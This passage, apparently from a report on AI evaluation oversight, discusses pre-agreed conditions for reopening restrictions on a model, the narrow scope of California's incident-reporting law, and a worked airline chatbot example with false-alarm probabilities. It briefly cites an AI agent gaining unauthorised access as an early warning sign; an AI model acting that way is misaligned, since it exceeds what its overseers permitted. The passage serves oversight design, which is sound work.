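Overseers and developers can also agree in advance on events that will lift a restriction, such as a failure in the reserve, a change to the model, or a rise in the excluded share of real use from 1% to 2%. The developer then has to accept possible delays, and evaluators have to stay available after they finish their main work.

A badly chosen condition may never be met. California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger this requirement. A condition based on early signs, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access, would have been met sooner.

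A very sensitive condition will cause more false alarms. Suppose the airline would tolerate failures in 0.1% of long conversations but not in 1%, and the testers have a reserve of 300:

| Failures needed to reopen the scope | Chance of reopening if 0.1% fail | Chance of reopening if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26% | 95% |
| Two | 4% | 80% |

Requiring two failures avoids most unnecessary investigations, but it misses a dangerous chatbot one time in five. For minor failures, that may be a sensible compromise. If a single failure could strand a family abroad, the airline should reopen the scope after the first one.
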